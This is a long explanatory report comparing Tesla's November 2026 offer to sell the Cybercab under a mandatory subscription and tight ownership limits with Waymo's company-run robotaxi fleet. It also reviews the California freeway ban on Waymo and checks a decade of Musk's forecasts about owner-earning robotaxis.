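# Selling Driverless Cars or Keeping Them: Tesla's Cybercab Offer and Waymo's Company-Run Fleet

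## Two ways to run driverless cars, and what happened in November 2026

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Passengers book it in a phone app, as with Uber, and after each trip the car drives itself to the next passenger or to a depot to charge. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi company in the United States. It runs its own cars and sells rides in them. Tesla, the electric-car maker led by Elon Musk, has had a robotaxi service since June 2025, when it started with about a dozen cars in Austin, Texas. In November 2026 Tesla also began inviting selected customers to buy a driverless car called the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals.

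A company with a working driverless car can keep it and sell rides, or it can sell the car. Waymo and Tesla differ in degree on this choice, because Tesla also runs a fleet and plans to keep doing so. Musk said on an October 2026 earnings call that Tesla would own the "vast majority" of Cybercabs, as Hogan reports in *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*. Private buyers are, at least for now, a small addition to a business that otherwise looks a lot like Waymo's.

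### What "driverless" means, and where it applies

A car is driverless when nobody on board has the job of watching the road or taking over. Waymo's researchers use the term "rider-only", which *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, defines as having no human driver in the vehicle or operating it remotely. The paper classes Waymo's system as level 4 on the scale of the engineering body SAE, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). A level 4 car does all the driving, but only under conditions set by the company. Companies still have remote staff who advise a stuck car and, in some systems, move it, which is called remote assistance.

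An ordinary Tesla using FSD (Supervised) still needs a driver, although a passenger in the back may not feel the difference. FSD stands for Full Self-Driving. The software steers and brakes on the owner's own trips, but the owner has to keep watching and take over when it makes a mistake. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) describes it as driver-assistance software. The names are easy to confuse because the Model Y cars in Tesla's robotaxi fleet run on what Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab now available for ride-hailing* also calls full self-driving software. A car is not driverless if someone in it must be ready to take over, however rarely they have to.

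Much of Tesla's robotaxi service has run with a safety monitor in the car to watch it. By July 2026 paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles in Tesla's robotaxis, but only 380,000 of those miles, about 15 per cent, were in cars without a monitor, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

Both companies keep their cars inside a service area, a mapped zone set by the company where the car will drive itself. The companies expand these zones piece by piece. In late October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles within a week across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

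The zone a state permits can be much larger than the zone passengers can use. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants and restricts permits for driverless cars. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved a larger Northern California area for Waymo, which is shown on a map on the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) website. CBS News noted that Waymo had given no timetable for sending cars into the newly permitted parts. Some roads inside a zone can also be off limits, especially freeways.

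A robotaxi service may cover only part of a city. In July 2026 Tesla's zones in Houston, Miami, Tampa and Orlando covered quieter neighbourhoods outside the centres. When Reuters tried the service in Dallas and Houston in the weeks after it opened there, its reporters faced long waits and sometimes found no car at all. These boundaries matter more to someone who buys a Cybercab than to a passenger, who can call a different taxi. A private Cybercab drives only where Tesla already runs its robotaxi service, which means parts of Texas and Florida, according to Potter in *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*.

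### Who owns the car and who rides in it

People often run together three arrangements that are quite different as businesses.

In a company-run fleet, the company that sells the rides controls and operates the cars. It may hire contractors to clean them or find passengers through a partner's app, but it decides where the cars go and bears the cost when they sit idle. Waymo and Tesla's current robotaxi service both work this way. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice-president of engineering, said in October that every Cybercab then being built in Texas was going into Tesla's own fleet.

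A driverless car sold for private use is closer to an ordinary family car, because the buyer rides in it and no stranger pays a fare. Tesla's November offer is of this kind. The announcement, quoted in Levin's *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To 'Select Customers' At $29,990*, invited customers to buy a Cybercab "for personal use". But the car does not operate unless the owner pays Tesla a monthly fee, which the company calls the Autonomy Subscription.

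An owner-supplied car belongs to a private person who lends it to a robotaxi network for a share of the fares. Musk has talked about this for years, mostly in connection with the Model 3 and Model Y, and Hogan recalls that it was a big part of the pitch when Tesla unveiled the Cybercab. The idea has persisted. In September 2026, when the public in Austin could first book Cybercab rides, Tesla also put up a web form for people interested in buying a fleet of Cybercabs for commercial use or building places to service them. The form collected names but did not set up a working scheme, and Tesla was not selling the car to the public at that point.

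Private use and owner supply are easy to confuse because one car could in principle do both, taking its owner to work at eight and then carrying strangers until five. But the finances are different. Someone buying a Cybercab to ride in has to compare it with other cars or with the price of taxi rides, while someone buying one to earn money has to consider how much it will bring in from fares after the cost of cleaning, charging and repairs.

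### The events of 11 to 17 November

The California DMV acted first, changing Waymo's permit on Wednesday 11 November 2026 to bar the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Several of the cars had driven into active road works, as Potter recounts in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A DMV spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) said the restriction applies to "operating or testing" driverless vehicles on any California freeway. The public did not yet know about the restriction.

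On Friday 13 November, Tesla announced on X that it would offer the Cybercab to customers it picked, for $29,990 plus the subscription. The first deliveries were due in Austin in December.

The DMV's order became public on Tuesday 17 November. News came the same day that Waymo had stopped freeway rides nationwide, although the DMV has authority only in California. Waymo said it was taking its cars off freeways to evaluate how they performed there, as Dnistran reports in *Waymo Pulls Its Robotaxis Off All U.S. Highways After California Ban*. The change affected the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Rides on city streets continued. Freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel also continued, as Anderson (2026) notes in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*; the DMV had restricted only cars with nobody behind the wheel.

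The DMV ordered the ban two days before Tesla announced the sale, in the same calendar week, but the public did not learn of the order until four days after the announcement, in the following calendar week. The nationwide pause came on the seventh day, counting the day of the order as the first. The timing looks like coincidence, because Tesla had already said in October, before the DMV acted, that it was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year.

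### How large the two fleets are

Waymo says it serves 13 areas, according to a 17 November report, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Other counts go as high as 15. When Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened at the start of September, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) put the total at 13, while *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put it at 14. By October, Herger's count was 15 in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026), and Potter also gave 15 in November.

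Growth over the autumn cannot fully explain the difference, because the figures of 13 and 15 both appeared in the same two days of November. The evidence is too weak to establish the reason, but writers may differ over whether neighbouring cities make one area or two, or whether a place counts before everybody there can book a ride. The company's figure of 13 is the safer one to use.

Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, according to a Semafor report summarised in Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, and Herger puts the figure at 4,000 to 4,500. The firmest ride count comes from California, where companies have to report to the state. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000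 a week, its busiest month in the state so far. The national total must be higher, since Waymo also runs in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and other cities outside California.

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Those five figures add up to the full total, so the count appears to leave out any miles driven in newer places such as Miami. The cars may or may not have been carrying passengers during these miles.

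Tesla's service is younger and its figures change faster. In July 2026 its cars were driving without a monitor in six cities in two states, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. The Cybercab itself was carrying passengers only in Austin and Dallas at the start of December, with Miami to follow on 10 December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

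Counts of Tesla's driverless cars vary with the source and what it includes. Texas's register of driverless vehicles listed 1,507 Teslas (773 Cybercabs and 734 Model Ys) and 1,321 Waymos on 17 November, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Later that month the register listed 1,107 Cybercabs, but riders had spotted only 518 of them, as Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. A registered car may be parked rather than in use. Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that draws on public data and riders' sightings, put Tesla's whole fleet at a little over 1,300 in early December, fewer than the register had listed in Texas alone two weeks earlier.

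Human monitors also make driverless cars harder to count. Tesla's Model Ys in Dallas did not run round the clock with nobody in the driver's seat until 11 November. Before then, they counted as Tesla robotaxis but not always as driverless cars.

In October Musk responded to a Robotaxi Tracker chart for Austin by saying that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles there without a monitor in the week ending 18 October, up 30 per cent on the week before, while Waymo's figure was 406,000. But Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that the two figures cover different periods. Tesla reports every week, and Waymo about three months after each quarter ends, so the chart compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's weekly average for April to June. Tesla may well have been ahead in Austin by October, but the chart cannot confirm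 it.

Nationwide, Waymo led by a much wider margin. It averaged 3.90 million miles a week in the same spring quarter, about seven times the 558,000 Tesla drove in its best week. Waymo drove more miles in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did across its entire network. Nearly four-fifths of Tesla's miles in its best week were in Austin, so Austin is a poor guide to the rest of the country.

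Tesla's most recent figure is also the hardest to interpret. On 2 December it announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes that it did not make clear whether this included miles with a monitor on board. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that Tesla had announced 1 million miles without a monitor on 3 September. Even if every week from then until 18 October had matched the best one, the total would have been about 4.6 million. To reach 10 million by 2 December, the robotaxis would then have had to drive more than 800,000 miles a week without a monitor, half as much again as Tesla had ever driven in a week. That is possible, given growth of 30 per cent in a single week, but a total that included monitored miles would not require such an increase.

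## What a Cybercab buyer gets and gives up

Tesla's November offer combines a sale with a subscription. Axios obtained the first sales agreements, and *Tesla's Cybercab* (Muller, 2026) describes their terms and is the best evidence on the restrictions. Other outlets worked from the order page, the invitation email or the subscription contract. Their accounts agree on the main points and differ a little on what the monthly fee covers.

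### The offer

Tesla has no public order page for the Cybercab, and TechRadar's *Tesla’s Cybercab goes on sale for ‘personal use’* notes that the company has not explained who gets an invitation or how. Tesla invited the YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, who has promised to shave his head if any customer gets a Cybercab for less than $30,000 by the end of 2026. Tesla also has not said how many cars it will sell by invitation, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026).

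The Cybercab costs $29,990 before tax and comes with a 21-inch touchscreen and 20.1 cubic feet of luggage space. Ordering requires a $1,000 nonrefundable deposit. Tesla's standard order agreement likewise lets the company keep the order fee and deposit when a customer cancels. The Cybercab deposit holds a place in the December delivery window for Austin, the city shown on the ordering page (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*). Tesla does not guarantee the month, so a buyer still waiting in January would probably have little basis for a complaint under the contract.

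The Autonomy Subscription costs $299 a month, or $3,588 a year, and the purchase price includes the first month. Tesla can raise the fee with 30 days' notice. An owner who keeps using the service after Tesla changes the terms is treated as having accepted them, and one who cancels mid-month gets no refund for the remaining days. Potter calculates that the purchase price and fees total about $65,600 over ten years if neither changes, but the reported terms don't fix the fee for even one year.

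As of early December there appear to have been no reports of a private buyer receiving a car, or of Tesla changing the terms.

### What the $299 pays for

Muller lists the subscription's services as autonomous driving, connectivity, roadside assistance and routine maintenance, including tyres and windshield replacements. EconoTimes' *Tesla Puts Cybercab Ownership Behind a $299 Monthly Subscription* (2026) adds remote support, presumably the remote assistance that robotaxis get. Radar Digital's *Tesla Cybercab costs US$ 29,990 and requires a monthly subscription* (2026) mentions only "certain" maintenance services, so the cover probably has limits. Routine maintenance would not normally cover a worn-out battery or a dented door, and a careful buyer would want written terms for both.

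The owner pays separately for registration, insurance, parking, charging and cleaning. They must also meet Tesla's maintenance requirements, as Radar Digital reports, so an owner who skips a service visit could lose the use of the car.

Tesla offers buyers of its other cars a similar package as separate plans for maintenance, wheels and tyres, windshields, connectivity and FSD (Supervised). A Model Y owner can take the software without the tyre plan, or take neither and drive the car themselves. A Cybercab buyer has to take the whole bundle, because the car has no controls for a human driver.

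### Musk's remark that the fee is too high

On 14 November, the day after the announcement, Musk wrote on X that the monthly subscription fee was too high. He said it should match the cost of FSD and connectivity on other Teslas, which he put at about $115 a month. Radar Digital and EconoTimes report the same figure and reasoning. *马斯克称Cybercab每月299美元自动驾驶订阅费太高*, from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives an unusually full version of the post, in which Musk also said the car would be available across the United States once regulators approved it.

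Schock (2026) reports in *Cybercab* that FSD (Supervised) costs $99 a month and Premium Connectivity $9.99, for a total of $108.99. That roughly matches Musk's figure, and he may have rounded up or allowed for tax.

The $299 also pays for maintenance, tyres and windshields, but the $115 would not cover them. To charge $115, Tesla would have to either provide the upkeep free or bill for it separately, and Musk did not indicate which. The cut would save an owner $2,208 a year if Tesla kept the upkeep in the package, and less if it billed separately.

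The price of FSD could also change. Schock points out that Musk had until then talked of FSD getting more expensive once unsupervised driving reaches ordinary customers in 2027. If the Cybercab fee did follow the price of FSD, it would rise too.

The remark has had no visible effect so far. EconoTimes found that the order page still showed $299 the next day, and on 23 November *Tesla's Cybercab Has A Very Steep Monthly Ownership Cost You Can't Avoid* (Greenbaum, 2026) still gave the fee as about $300. Buyers who order in the hope of a $115 fee are still agreeing to pay $299.

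### What the owner may not do

According to Potter, the service areas open to a private Cybercab are in eight cities: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Tesla can enlarge, shrink or redraw these areas. They may also differ from the areas Tesla's robotaxis serve, so a street where robotaxis pick up passengers may be closed to a private Cybercab.

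Owners cannot sell or transfer the car without Tesla's permission. Muller reports a contractual penalty of at least $50,000 for doing so, about one and two-thirds times the price of the car. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a payment that is out of proportion to the harm done, so Tesla might not be able to collect all of it. But Tesla can also disable the car remotely without going to court, and someone who had just bought it second-hand would then want their money back from the seller.

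Tesla has used the $50,000 figure before. When it began delivering the Cybertruck, its electric pickup, some buyers immediately relisted their trucks at enormous mark-ups. Tesla responded with a clause giving it first refusal on any truck sold within a year of delivery, with a $50,000 penalty for owners who sold without its consent. It later dropped the clause, InsideEVs reported. The Cybercab version looks stricter, because Muller describes a general need for permission and mentions no end date.

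Owners generally cannot lend the car unless they ride along, although Tesla can make exceptions through its app. They also cannot use it for ride-hailing, deliveries or rental without Tesla's authorisation. According to EconoTimes, this applies to Tesla's own robotaxi network as well as to other companies' platforms. TechSpot calls this a ban, and in practice it is one until Tesla starts giving permission. Until then, owners cannot earn the income that Musk described to buyers when Tesla unveiled the car in 2024.

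Tesla can enforce all of this by suspending the driving software when an owner breaks the agreement. A Model Y owner would then just have to go back to driving, but a Cybercab owner could not use the car on public roads.

### How the terms work in four ordinary situations

An owner in Austin who is stuck at work might want the car to fetch a 15-year-old from football practice. Errands like this make a driverless car attractive, but the trip seems to be barred by default because the owner would not be riding along. Tesla could allow it through the app, though Muller treats the question as open. Before relying on the car, a parent would need to know how old the passenger must be, whether permission covers one trip or all of them, and whether picking up a member of the household counts as lending at all. The owner could ride along to pick up one teenager but not two, because the car has only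 two seats.

The car will not make a trip outside the service area, and the owner cannot take over and drive. San Antonio is about 80 miles from Austin and both cities are on Tesla's list, but the car could drive between them only if Tesla opened the road connecting them. Muller reports that road trips are restricted or need Tesla's approval, but does not say how an owner would get it.

The harder problem is that Tesla can shrink an area on its map, which could leave an owner's street outside it. Neither Muller nor EconoTimes reports any right to a refund or a lower fee if that happens. The owner carries this risk, though it may never materialize, since Tesla's plans point towards larger areas.

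If the owner takes a job in Denver, which is not one of the eight cities, they will want to sell the car, because it cannot drive there and would be no use on arrival. The sale needs Tesla's permission. The terms, at least as described in published accounts, leave open whether Tesla would have to give permission to an owner with a good reason, how long it could take to answer, and whether it might offer to buy the car back. The market would be small in any case, because a buyer would have to live in one of Tesla's areas and pay the subscription at whatever it cost by then. An owner who could not sell could cancel the $299 subscription, but the car would then sit in a garage in Austin, and registering and parking it would still cost money.

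The last case is a missed payment, for example because a bank card has expired. Even an owner who paid the full $29,990 in cash needs an active subscription to use the car. An owner who cancels cannot use the car while the subscription is inactive, according to Radar Digital, which suggests that paying again would restore access.

It is unclear from the accounts how quickly Tesla would act after a missed payment. Tesla's agreement for FSD (Supervised) subscriptions in Ireland allows it to suspend the software after a failed payment only once it has given notice. It would be surprising if Cybercab owners got no warning, but the Irish contract is weak evidence for what happens in Texas because it covers a different product under different consumer law. A few days' grace matters far more for a Cybercab than for FSD, because the owner may need the car to get to work.

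### Compared with buying or leasing an ordinary car

The table below compares the reported Cybercab terms with what is usual for an ordinary car in the United States. Leases vary, so the middle column describes what is common.

| | Ordinary car, bought | Ordinary car, leased | Cybercab, bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of value over time | Falls on the owner | Falls mostly on the leasing company, beyond what the payments cover | Falls on the owner |
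| Monthly payment | None, once any loan is paid off | Fixed for the term | $299, which Tesla can raise with 30 days' notice |
| Where it can go | Any public road | Any public road, usually with a limit on total miles | Areas that Tesla sets and can change |
| Lending it to family | Owner decides | Usually allowed | Only with the owner on board, unless Tesla agrees |
| Selling it | Owner decides | Not possible, though many leases offer the option to buy | Only with Tesla's permission |
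| Using it for paid work | Owner decides, if the insurer agrees | Often forbidden | Only with Tesla's permission |
| Routine maintenance | Owner pays | Driver usually pays | Covered by the subscription |
| Stopping payment | Lender can repossess if there is a loan | Leasing company can repossess | Car stops working |

The Cybercab is closer to the lease on most rows. It is stricter than a lease about taking the car to another state and letting a spouse use it, both of which a lease usually allows.

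The large exception is loss of value. People accept restrictions on a leased car partly because someone else owns it, takes it back after two or three years and bears the loss in value. The Cybercab buyer accepts similar restrictions and bears that loss too. Tesla could sharply reduce the car's value by raising the fee, cutting a service area or bringing out a better model. A lease also fixes the payment for its term. However, a Cybercab owner can cancel the subscription at any time, while ending a lease early is often expensive.

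A lease would therefore suit these terms better than a sale. If Tesla rented out the Cybercab for, say, $600 a month with everything included, hardly anyone would find it strange that the company wanted some control over who used the car and where it went. People complain about these conditions because they come with a purchase.

Even after selling a Cybercab, Tesla also keeps a large say in where it goes, who may ride in it, whether it earns money and when it has to stop, much as Waymo does with its own fleet. The buyer takes on the cost of the car, parking, charging, cleaning and depreciation.

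In return, the buyer gets a car that no stranger uses. It is there in the morning without a wait, and a child's seat or a gym bag can stay in it overnight. That may be worth a good deal to someone whose home and workplace are well inside one of Tesla's areas and who has waited for a robotaxi that never came. It is worth most to people who cannot drive. They can't use most other cars without a driver, so they lose nothing by not having a steering wheel.

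### Whether this counts as ownership

Critics say that buyers own a Cybercab in name only. Creative Bloq's *The Tesla Cybercab sounds like the ultimate subscription trap* makes this charge in its title. People made the same complaint before the Cybercab offer, when Musk announced in January 2026 that Tesla would stop selling FSD outright and offer it only for a monthly fee. *Customers lament Tesla’s move toward monthly fees for self-driving cars* (Bove, 2026) reports one reaction as "You will own nothing and be happy". That description fits the Cybercab better than it fit FSD, where it was an exaggeration because customers still had cars they could drive.

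The best reply is that the fee covers continuing costs. Some of it goes on upkeep, which every car owner pays for in some way, and some on running the driving system, which continues after the sale. Somebody has to update the software when a junction changes or a fault turns up, and be available when a car gets stuck. If Tesla charged only once, it would have to fund that work from money it received years earlier, which would give it a strong reason to stop supporting old cars. Some continuing charge seems hard to avoid, although this does not show that $299 is the right amount, and Musk evidently thinks it is not.

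Tesla also has good reason to limit the Cybercab to fixed service areas. It wrote the driving software, and nobody on board can take over if the car meets a road it cannot handle.

This reply is a much weaker defense of the limits on selling and lending. Tesla has a fair reason to want to know who owns each car, since it needs somebody to bill and to contact about a recall. It could find out by requiring the seller to notify it and the new owner to sign the subscription agreement. A right to refuse the sale, backed by a penalty larger than the price of the car, goes well beyond this. That right would stop people reselling at a mark-up while Cybercabs are scarce, as happened with the Cybertruck, but this reason goes away once Tesla can build enough of them. The lending rule is even more puzzling, because Tesla's robotaxis already carry strangers with no owner on board.

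Tesla's defenders can answer that these are only the first buyers. According to Hogan's summary, Musk said in October that customers would more or less be beta testers. Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, describes the first deliveries as a small pilot to study how ownership, delivery and fleet management work once cars leave Tesla's direct control. On that view the tight terms make sense, and Tesla can relax them when it has learned what goes wrong. Until then, it may want to know that the person in the car is the one who agreed to the terms, and to avoid losing track of trial cars that are resold.

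This reasonably explains why the terms are strict now, and Tesla has dropped a restriction before, on the Cybertruck. But people who test an unfinished product usually get it free or cheaply, or can return it afterward. Cybercab buyers pay the full price and a nonrefundable deposit, and Muller reports no end date for the restrictions. The Cybertruck's resale clause lasted only a year. If Tesla sees this as a trial, it could put a similar limit in the Cybercab agreement, or promise to buy the car back from anyone who wants to leave.

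## Musk's plan for cars that earn money for their owners, 2016 to 2026

Tesla forbids Cybercab buyers from charging fares without its authorisation. For the ten years before that, Musk told customers that a driverless Tesla would earn its owner money. He predicted dates, fleet sizes and yearly profits, and enough time has now passed to check most of these predictions.

### The argument at its strongest

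The plan starts from how little people use their cars. In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, an essay on Tesla's website, Musk (2016) wrote that they use them for 5 to 10 per cent of the day, or about 70 minutes to two and a half hours. He gave much the same figure on an earnings call in January 2026, saying that people drive about an hour and a half a day, or ten or eleven of the 168 hours in a week, according to the transcript on the investors' site Stock Alarm. This part of the argument is hard to dispute, because owners pay for the car all week but use it for only a small part of that time.

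Driverless software is supposed to let a car earn money while its owner works or sleeps. Someone who owns an ordinary car can already earn money with it by driving for Uber, but mostly they are selling their own time. Musk also thought that Tesla could make cars it had already sold driverless, because it was building cameras and a computer into each one and could send new software over the internet. The rest of the argument depends on this step, which could turn those cars into a very large taxi fleet without anybody having to build a new one.

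Musk's plan also depends on owners being willing to lend their cars. They would only have to tap a button in the Tesla app, and the car would carry passengers until they wanted it back. Few people would let strangers into their car for a small amount of money, but more might if the fares covered the monthly car payment. Airbnb, the home-rental site to which Musk often compares the plan, found many people willing to let strangers sleep in their homes.

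An owner who bought the car for personal use would have paid for it anyway, so fares only need to cover the extra electricity, cleaning and wear, plus Tesla's cut. Anything left over makes the car cheaper to own. In the 2016 essay, Musk wrote that this income would offset much of the monthly loan or lease cost and might at times exceed it, to the point where "almost anyone could own a Tesla".

If all of this holds, owners get a cheaper car and Tesla gets a fleet that other people have paid for. Apart from the software, the weakest part of the argument is the assumption that idle hours can be turned into income. Hardly anyone wants a taxi at three in the morning, when a car is sitting idle. Today's fares are also a poor guide to what a car would earn once a million other owners had added theirs to the fleet.

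### 2016 to 2018: a Tesla fleet only where owners' cars ran short

In the original plan, owners would supply most of the cars. Tesla would run its own fleet only in cities where customers lent too few cars to meet demand.

The essay was fairly cautious about timing. Musk warned that refining the software would take much longer than installing the hardware, and he expected regulators worldwide to want something like 6 billion miles of driving before giving approval. Tesla's cars were then logging just over 3 million miles a day. At that pace, reaching 6 billion would have taken about 2,000 days, until early 2022, though a growing fleet would have got there sooner.

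Tesla named the scheme the Tesla Network in October 2016. The name appeared in a website disclaimer about the self-driving features of new cars, and Tesla said it would release details the following year, according to *Tesla Plans To Roll Out Uber-Style Ride Service* (2016), a Reuters story in Fortune. Later that month, Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla had also told owners they could not use self-driving cars to earn money through Uber or Lyft. Tesla therefore intended from the start to control who could earn fares with its cars.

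On an earnings call on 26 October 2016, an analyst asked whether the network was meant to sell cars or to become a business in itself. Musk said it was a bit of both and that owners would get most of the money. He objected to describing it as a fight between Tesla and Uber. "It's the people versus Uber," he said, as Mott reported for the website Inverse. According to the *Q3 2016 Earnings Call Transcript* (2016), he also said he was "highly confident" that the cameras, sensors and computer in the cars Tesla was then building were enough for full autonomy.

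Musk described the same division of roles on a call in October 2018. "The company-owned fleet will just be where there aren't enough customer cars," he said (Electrek, 2018). He called the scheme a combination of Uber and Airbnb and suggested that Tesla would keep about 30 per cent, comparing this to what Apple charges in its App Store.

### April 2019: a million robotaxis and $30,000 a year

Musk put dates and large numbers on the plan at Autonomy Day, an investor event on 22 April 2019. "Next year for sure, we will have over a million robotaxis on the road," he said, as The Drive reported. He was counting customers' cars, which an over-the-air update would turn into taxis.

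Musk also forecast that the average robotaxi would make $30,000 a year in gross profit, of which Tesla would take 30 per cent and the owner would keep $21,000 (Fortune, 2019). The owner's share comes to $1,750 a month, several times the payment on an ordinary car lease. Musk did not specify whether the car would have to operate full time to earn this.

The two accounts of what an owner would earn differ by $9,000 a year, a large discrepancy for a pitch to investors. The Australian site Carsales reported that the owner would make $30,000 a year after Tesla had taken 25 to 30 per cent, over a service life of 11 years and at a cost of 18 US cents a mile. That would total $330,000. Musk said of some of the figures, "We just randomly threw some numbers on there," according to The Truth About Cars' *Horses and Guinea Pigs* (2019).

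A busy taxi with no driver to pay might make the $30,000 a year that Musk forecast. On the January 2026 call, he expected a driverless car to work 50 or 60 hours a week, which would leave 40 to 50 hours for paying passengers after the owner's own trips. To make $30,000 in those hours, a car would need a profit of roughly $12 to $14 an hour before Tesla's cut. But Musk's forecast was for the average car, and the average Tesla spends its nights in a suburb, where demand for rides is probably lower.

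Tesla went further and described its cars as an "appreciating asset", according to Electrek's *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*. Cars normally lose value every year, but a Tesla was supposed to gain value once it could earn fares. Electrek writes that Tesla charged up to $15,000 for the FSD software on this promise. In January 2026, Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, put paying FSD customers at nearly 1.1 million. Almost 70 per cent of them, or about 750,000 people, had bought the software outright. Many presumably just wanted help with driving, but anyone who bought it to earn fares has had no return so far.

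Musk qualified his 2019 forecast by saying that the robotaxis would not run everywhere, because some regulators would not have approved them yet. The actual problem was that in 2020 Tesla had no driverless software in customers' cars for a regulator to approve.

### 2024 to January 2026: the promise returns

In 2024 Musk was as enthusiastic about the plan as he had been five years earlier, but he gave fewer figures. On an April earnings call, he said that switching on autonomy across Tesla's existing cars might be "the biggest asset value appreciation in history" (Fortune, 2024). At the June shareholder meeting, he described owners sending their cars out to work and summoning them back. Owners would still get most of the income, but Tesla would now take a set margin, for which EVwire's summary gives no percentage.

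Musk unveiled the Cybercab on 10 October 2024 and told the crowd that its owners could also make money from it. According to Fortune (2024), he said that cars do nothing "the vast majority of the time" and that people could use autonomous ones perhaps five times more. Until then he had mostly talked about earning extra money from a family car. The Cybercab was designed as a taxi, so fares were a more natural reason to buy one.

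In July 2025, a month after Tesla's robotaxi service opened in Austin, Musk said owners' cars would join it "confidently next year", but he could not name the month. He admitted that Tesla had not "thought hard" about the details and said the service first had to work with vehicles "fully under our control" (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own*).

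The best-known version of the promise dates from the January 2026 call. Musk said owners could add their cars to the fleet or take them out again, as people do with a house on Airbnb, and many might earn more than their lease cost them. Jain (2026), in *'Get Paid To Own A Tesla'*, quotes him as saying, "You basically get paid to own a Tesla." Stock Alarm's transcript has the slightly softer "kind of like you get paid to own a Tesla".

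He said Tesla had "millions of cars with AI4" that could do this, referring to the computer it has installed since 2023. That excludes many of the cars he had counted in 2018, when he believed that every Tesla built since October 2016 would be able to drive itself. Before the October 2026 earnings call, shareholders asked when owners of cars with Hardware 3, the computer Tesla introduced in 2019, would learn whether they could upgrade for free. They wrote that Tesla had acknowledged that these cars could not support unsupervised driving. The question was the fifth most popular by shares held, but Tesla skipped it, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Someone who bought a Model 3 in the spring of 2019, expecting a million robotaxis the next year, may never be able to lend it without a new computer.

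These are the main forecasts and what had come of them by early December 2026:

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Owners lend cars through the app, at times earning more than the loan or lease costs; no date | Tesla has not opened its network to owners' cars |
| October 2016 | Cars then in production have the hardware for full autonomy | Cars with the newer Hardware 3 still need a driver |
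| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Service began in June 2025 with about a dozen cars; a little over 1,300 now |
| April 2019 | $30,000 gross profit a year per car, about $21,000 of it for the owner | Owners have earned nothing |
| April 2019 | A Tesla with no steering wheel by 2022 | Public rides in the Cybercab began in September 2026 |
| October 2024 | Owners earn fares with a Cybercab priced below $30,000 | Price $29,990 plus a subscription; no fares without Tesla's permission |
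| July 2025 | Owners' cars join the network in 2026 | Not yet, with less than four weeks left |
| January 2026 | Driverless Teslas in dozens of major cities by the end of the year | Fewer than ten cities; the Cybercab itself carries passengers only in Austin and Dallas, with Miami due on 10 December |

The Cybercab's price is the only forecast that was about right, and only if the $299 a month is excluded. Six years after the deadline, the forecast fleet is still more than 700 times the size of the actual one. Tesla has still made real progress, going from no robotaxis in 2019 to a working service now. But it built that service with its own cars, which under the 2016 plan were supposed to supplement customers' cars where there were too few of them.

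### What Tesla did in 2026

In September, Tesla put up a web form that was its first practical step towards letting outsiders earn from robotaxis. The form, headed "Help Us Build Our Robotaxi Network", had fields for a name, contact details and a company. People could choose only one of four options: buying a fleet of Cybercabs, building "mobility hubs and infrastructure", collaborating on events, or "other". None was specifically for Model Y owners who wanted to lend out their cars.

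Axios described the form as part of Tesla's plan to grow by inviting individuals and entrepreneurs to run their own cars alongside the company's. Electrek, which often criticizes Tesla, called it a betrayal of the people who had paid for FSD. The two descriptions are compatible, since Tesla may well want outside money for its network, and a business buying fifty Cybercabs is a simpler partner than fifty households with one car each.

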